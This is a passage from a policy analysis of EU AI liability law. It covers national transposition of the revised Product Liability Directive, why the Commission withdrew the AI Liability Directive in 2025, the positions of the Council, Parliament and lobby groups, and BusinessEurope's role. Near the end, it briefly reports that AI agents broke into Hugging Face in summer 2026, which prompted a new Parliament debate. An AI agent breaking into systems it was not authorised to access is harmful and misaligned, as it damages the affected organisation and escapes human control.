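Even with 24 months, many countries have struggled to meet the deadline of 9 December 2026. The most recent EU-wide count, from late summer, is in the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

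Some countries have acted since then. Germany's new law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria consulted on its draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on private companies, so victims in countries that miss the deadline will rely mainly on older national law until their national parliaments act. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules everywhere.

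The new national laws will also differ, although the directive requires full harmonisation. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Sweden and Finland had dropped the word "excessive" from the requirement that a claimant face "excessive difficulties" before a court presumes a defect or causal link. This could make the presumption easier to obtain there than elsewhere in the EU. Denmark plans to keep its own rules, which require a distributor to disprove fault once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link.

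### Would the directive have prevented 27 different regimes?

BusinessEurope itself warned of fragmentation in April 2023, citing the Commission's impact assessment, and gave this as its reason for supporting a fault-based regime in principle. This was in tension with its demand for proof of need, because if countries are likely to develop different rules, the EU has a reason to act before they do.

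Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, used the fragmentation argument to dispute the view that withdrawing the directive simplified the law. The paper calls the belief that fewer EU rules mean a lighter burden the "fragmentation fallacy". Companies must now deal with 27 national regimes for harms outside the revised Product Liability Directive, each with its own rules on evidence and causation. Nannini expects this to favour large American companies, which can afford lawyers in every country, over European start-ups.

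Nannini is right that the 27 national regimes are a burden, but the withdrawal did not create them. The AI Liability Directive would have made their rules on disclosure and presumptions more alike, but it would not have produced a single regime, because it left most of liability law to the member states. National versions of the revised Product Liability Directive differ even though it gives countries much less freedom, which suggests that this limited alignment might also have been hard to achieve.

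Nannini cites research finding that the EU's data protection regulation cut company profits by 8.1% on average, and by slightly more for small firms. That regulation applies across the EU, so an opponent of the AI Liability Directive could also use this figure as evidence that common rules are expensive.

Frattone argues more modestly that companies would have needed experts in national liability law with or without the directive, because it changed only procedure. In her view, the withdrawal therefore hurts victims more than it hurts companies. It also removes an incentive to comply with the AI Act, which gives individuals few rights beyond the rights to an explanation and to complain to the authorities.

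### Is existing law enough?

BusinessEurope came closest to saying that existing law was enough when it discussed stand-alone software. It saw no legal gap there because people could already rely on data protection law, the rules on medical devices and national liability law. This argument is reasonable where national law is generous to claimants, but less convincing in a country like Belgium, which BusinessEurope itself noted has no pre-trial disclosure.

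Courts may close part of the gap without new legislation. Nannini cites Rimkute's argument that judges will still have to respect the EU principle of effectiveness, which stops national procedures from making EU rights excessively difficult to exercise. In cases involving breaches of the AI Act, this could produce results similar to those the directive intended. Nannini expects the results to vary considerably between countries, and victims would have to bring the cases first.

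Politicians who oppose new liability rules often point to the AI Act instead. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, repeatedly said at a summit in October 2026 that the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called the Act a full rulebook in a debate later that month. Both may be right about preventing harm, but the Act does not provide compensation when harm occurs.

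In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) rejects the directive but argues that the EU needs a different one. The study recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim, so that someone like the pedestrian hit by the drone would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, the study found both the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive insufficient for such systems. Bertolini criticised the withdrawal because it would probably lead to fragmentation, but, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), considered the original proposal worse than no legislation.

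## Why did the Commission withdraw the proposal, and did BusinessEurope's paper play a part?

The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Several governments had questioned the proposal in 2024, but their talks were still at an early stage when a new Commission, intent on cutting regulation, decided to withdraw it. BusinessEurope's paper probably played little part. It did not ask for withdrawal in 2023, and the directive was not among the proposals BusinessEurope said it wanted withdrawn in January 2025. Twelve other industry associations asked for the directive's withdrawal 13 days before the Commission announced it.

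### Doubts in the Council

Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes governments' diplomats as indifferent to the directive at first. Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024, sent the other governments a questionnaire after the Commission had updated the text.

Disclosure of evidence caused the most discussion. Nannini reports that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania pointed out that they had no comparable procedure. In a follow-up paper, the Council of the EU presidency asked whether governments accepted the extra help for potential claimants, given a problem with legal costs. In most member states the losing side pays, so a victim who has to sue several companies to find the responsible one may have to pay the other companies' legal fees.

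France led the opposition. By October 2024 it was telling the other governments that the proposal "does not seem justified" and might "do more harm than good", because national liability law already existed. Belgium, Austria and Czechia also had reservations, and Czechia said nobody had produced court cases showing a need for the directive. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden liked the directive's aims but found it too complex. The Dutch suggested workshops on concrete cases to find out how the directive would work in practice.

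Hungary tried to revive interest by making the proposal more favourable to claimants. Its discussion paper would have made it much easier for a court to presume the causal link, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table*. This does not seem to have persuaded the sceptics. At a technical meeting on 11 November, several governments questioned the directive's added value, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

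### A divided Parliament

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee was in charge of the directive. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position, was Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party. The committee had asked Parliament's research service for a further impact assessment. Published in September 2024, it recommended broadening the law to cover general-purpose AI and other software, and making it a regulation instead of a directive.

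By contrast, the rapporteur for the internal market committee, which only had to give an opinion, opposed the directive. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, called it premature and unnecessary in a draft opinion in January 2025. At a debate on 28 January he said the EU should first see the full impact of the revised Product Liability Directive, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The German liberal Svenja Hahn said many stakeholders she had met wanted the proposal withdrawn because they knew of no case that existing law failed to cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive.

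Voss defended the proposal as a way to bring 27 national liability laws closer together, but said "we will consider dropping it" if it could not add value for businesses, consumers or member states.

The next day, 12 industry associations urged EU policymakers to support withdrawal. MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025) lists them, including the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the technology lobby CCIA Europe, the pharmaceutical federation EFPIA and Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries. The associations argued that the directive would add legal complexity and discourage investment, and that the EU should at least test the revised Product Liability Directive in practice before adopting another liability law.

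Two of BusinessEurope's supporting points are weak. It said Parliament's research service had confirmed that there was no evidence of a clear legal gap, but the finding it cited was that the Commission's impact assessment did not clearly explain how the directive would interact with other laws, which is a different criticism. BusinessEurope also feared that the directive would disrupt the contracts that companies in a supply chain use to divide liability among themselves, although the directive covered only claims that do not arise from a contract.

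The legal affairs committee held a hearing on 30 January. Voss planned to publish his draft report on 4 June 2025, followed by a committee vote in January 2026 and a full Parliament vote in February.

### From announcement to formal withdrawal

The Commission interrupted this timetable on the evening of 11 February 2025, when it published a work programme for the year that listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make a new proposal or choose another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

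US Vice President JD Vance had spoken against heavy AI regulation at a summit in Paris the same day. According to Nannini, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was still defending it in public that day. Voss accused the Commission on LinkedIn of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". His post disappeared within 24 hours. Nannini assumes that the leaders of Voss's party pressured him, but gives no direct evidence.

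The announcement did not immediately end the procedure. A Commission official told the internal market committee that the Commission was waiting for the official views of Parliament and the member states, and would then "carefully think about the withdrawal", according to Newswav's *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August*.

Supporters used the time to protest. In an open letter, civil society organisations asked the Commission for a robust liability framework. Nannini attributes a letter of 7 April to Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, but cites the European consumer organisation BEUC for it, so it may be the civil society letter. According to Nannini, the letter's main argument was that withdrawal broke a bargain, because negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AI Liability Directive would provide them.

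Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reports that on 20 May the internal market committee adopted its opinion by 32 votes to 15, rejecting the Commission's text outright. The committee also asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejection, according to Parliament's summary of the file. Nannini mistakenly writes that the committee voted in May to continue working on the rules.

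The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. It took legal form on 6 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) as notice C/2025/5423. The notice lists about 30 other proposals, including a 2017 privacy regulation for electronic communications and a 2023 regulation on patents essential to technical standards.

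Parliament or the Council could have challenged the withdrawal before the EU Court of Justice. In May 2025, Frattone wrote in Verfassungsblog that the Court would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

### Was the Council really deadlocked?

The official reason was plausible. The directive needed a qualified majority in the Council, which at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block. France, Italy, Belgium, Austria, Czechia and Lithuania had all raised doubts about the directive or difficulties with its disclosure rules, and together they have about 36% of the population.

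But the Commission was predicting a deadlock, since the governments had not yet voted. They had held only preliminary discussions in the Council, and Poland, which took over the chair in January 2025, had expressed interest in continuing them. A government without a procedure for pre-trial disclosure might have accepted the directive if the others had agreed to soften Article 3.

The directive was also fairly new for an abandoned proposal. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with Parliament and the Council, told reporters that the proposals marked for withdrawal were stuck, "at times for many years". This one had indeed advanced little since September 2022, according to Lexis+. But Parliament had spent much of that time waiting for the AI Act, and the Commission had updated the text only seven months before giving up on it.

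### The simplification agenda

The Council's doubts made the directive easy to drop, but a change in the Commission's own priorities better explains why the Commission dropped it in February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) promised to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. At the Paris summit, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised to cut red tape and acknowledged concerns about overlapping regulation. McGrath's defence of the directive suggests that the Commission was divided and that Virkkunen's side won.

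Virkkunen also objected to the directive itself. She argued that it would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). If the Commission had still wanted the directive, it could have proposed full harmonisation, as both BusinessEurope and Hacker had suggested, though this might have made agreement in the Council even harder.

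Some evidence counts against this explanation too. The directive contained no regular reporting duties, so withdrawing it would have contributed little to the 25% target. In the same work programme, the Commission promised innovative companies a single optional set of rules on matters such as insolvency and tax, to spare them "27 distinct legal regimes". The withdrawal left them facing different national rules on AI liability, so it fits the simplification agenda only if simplification means fewer EU laws.

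### Lobbying and American pressure

Industry lobbying clearly reached Parliament, because Hahn cited it in the January debate, but its effect on the Commission is harder to show. The joint statement called for the directive's withdrawal 13 days before the Commission announced it, but the Commission may already have decided by then. If an internal draft of the work programme from before 29 January listed the directive for withdrawal, that would show that the statement came too late to influence the decision, although earlier private lobbying could still have done so. If a draft from early February did not list it for withdrawal, that would be strong evidence that the statement had an effect.

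The similarity of the arguments is weak evidence of influence. Złotowski had asked the EU to wait for the revised Product Liability Directive one day before the associations published the same argument. BusinessEurope, Czechia and Hahn's stakeholders all pointed to the lack of court cases, but that point was already in the Commission's own public impact assessment.

Nannini thinks the timing of Vance's speech suggests that the Commission was deliberately moving closer to American priorities, but notes that EU officials publicly denied giving in to pressure. The speech itself is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission published its work programme that same evening and would probably have needed more than an afternoon to compile its list of dozens of withdrawals.

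American pressure before the speech could have mattered more. The new US administration had been in office for three weeks, and some of the associations behind the joint statement represent American companies. Records of American officials raising the directive with the Commission before February would support this explanation. Without such records, the 2024 objections from France and others are better evidence, because they came before the change of government in Washington. Frattone also accepts that American opposition may have had some influence, but thinks the directive's prospects were already poor.

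### What BusinessEurope did in 2025

BusinessEurope did not sign the joint statement of 29 January. One signatory, the Czech industry confederation SPCR, may well be a BusinessEurope member, since BusinessEurope has members in Czechia and SPCR's website hosts one of BusinessEurope's policy papers. But a national federation can sign a statement on its own behalf, so SPCR's signature would not show what BusinessEurope wanted.

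The paper on SPCR's website, BusinessEurope's *Reducing regulatory burden to restore the EU’s competitive edge* (2025), is better evidence. BusinessEurope published it on 22 January 2025, a week before the joint statement. Its 68 proposals for reducing regulation cover laws already in force and draft laws still under negotiation. BusinessEurope asks the Commission to withdraw three specific drafts, on late payments, traineeships and the tax treatment of company debt. The paper does not mention the AI Liability Directive or the Product Liability Directive.

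The AI Liability Directive would have fitted easily into the same paper, in which BusinessEurope complained about how the AI Act classifies high-risk products. BusinessEurope also repeated two of its themes from 2023, warning of frivolous lawsuits and asking for regulation of third-party litigation funding, but this time in relation to the EU's law on companies' responsibility for their supply chains.

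BusinessEurope had listed three proposals it wanted withdrawn, and the AI Liability Directive was not one of them. In its notice of October 2025, the Commission withdrew the directive but none of those three. The withdrawal is therefore hard to explain as a response to BusinessEurope's priorities.

BusinessEurope's director general, Markus J. Beyrer, commented on the work programme the day after its publication, but did not mention that the Commission planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. BusinessEurope (2025) welcomed the simplification agenda but worried that 123 pending proposals could outweigh it.

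BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU digital rulebook* (2025), a list of 29 suggestions, was published on 17 July, the day after the Commission approved the withdrawal. It does not mention the AI Liability Directive, and it mentions the Product Liability Directive only as one of several laws that define a product differently. Its main request on AI is to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by at least 24 months. In January 2026, too late to have affected the withdrawal, BusinessEurope combined these suggestions with its other lists from 2025 in an "Omnibook" (BusinessEurope, 2026).

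BusinessEurope's silence does not mean that it regretted the decision. One of its reasons for keeping the directive was that it offered an alternative to strict liability for AI, and this no longer applied once the revised Product Liability Directive covered all types of AI. BusinessEurope may have been content with the withdrawal without spending effort on it, or may have left the campaign to associations with more at stake.

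### Could the 2023 paper have had an indirect effect?

One of BusinessEurope's national federations could have taken arguments from the April 2023 paper to its country's justice ministry, which could have repeated them in the Council a year later. BusinessEurope's own publications would not show this.

Some of the governments' objections resemble those in the paper, including Belgium's point that it lacks pre-trial disclosure. But Belgian officials know their own court procedure and could have raised this without the paper. France's argument that national law was sufficient also went further than the position of BusinessEurope, which had supported a harmonised fault-based regime in principle.

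BusinessEurope's more unusual requests would be a better test of its influence. They include its narrower wording on an AI system's failure to produce an output and its connection test for people seeking evidence before a lawsuit. If a government had proposed either change in similar words, there would be reason to suspect that it had drawn on BusinessEurope's paper or Ibec's. Emails or meeting notes would be stronger evidence.

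Even then, these requests would have changed the directive rather than ended it. BusinessEurope may have contributed to the general impression that the proposal was complicated and unproven, but Eurochambres, several governments and members of Parliament also contributed to it. Nothing in BusinessEurope's 2023 paper or its publications of January, February and July 2025 connects the organisation specifically to the decision to withdraw the proposal.

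### The dispute of October 2026

Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right objected. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the earlier proposal's failure on "big reluctance by the Council".

This explanation matches the reason the Commission gave in February 2025, and the objections raised in 2024 support it. It also suits the Commission, because it leaves out both the internal market committee's vote for rejection and the Commission's own choice to stop before the governments had negotiated a text.

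Members of Parliament can ask for a new law, but only the Commission can propose one. If it did, it would face many of the same governments and probably a less accommodating BusinessEurope than in 2023. In its recommendations for Ireland's Council presidency in the second half of 2026, BusinessEurope repeated its call for "an immediate moratorium on all new regulatory burdens", according to Paulic's *BusinessEurope makes recommendations to future Irish Presidency of EU Council*. The group still wanted the Commission to withdraw the late payments proposal, one of the three it had named in January 2025.
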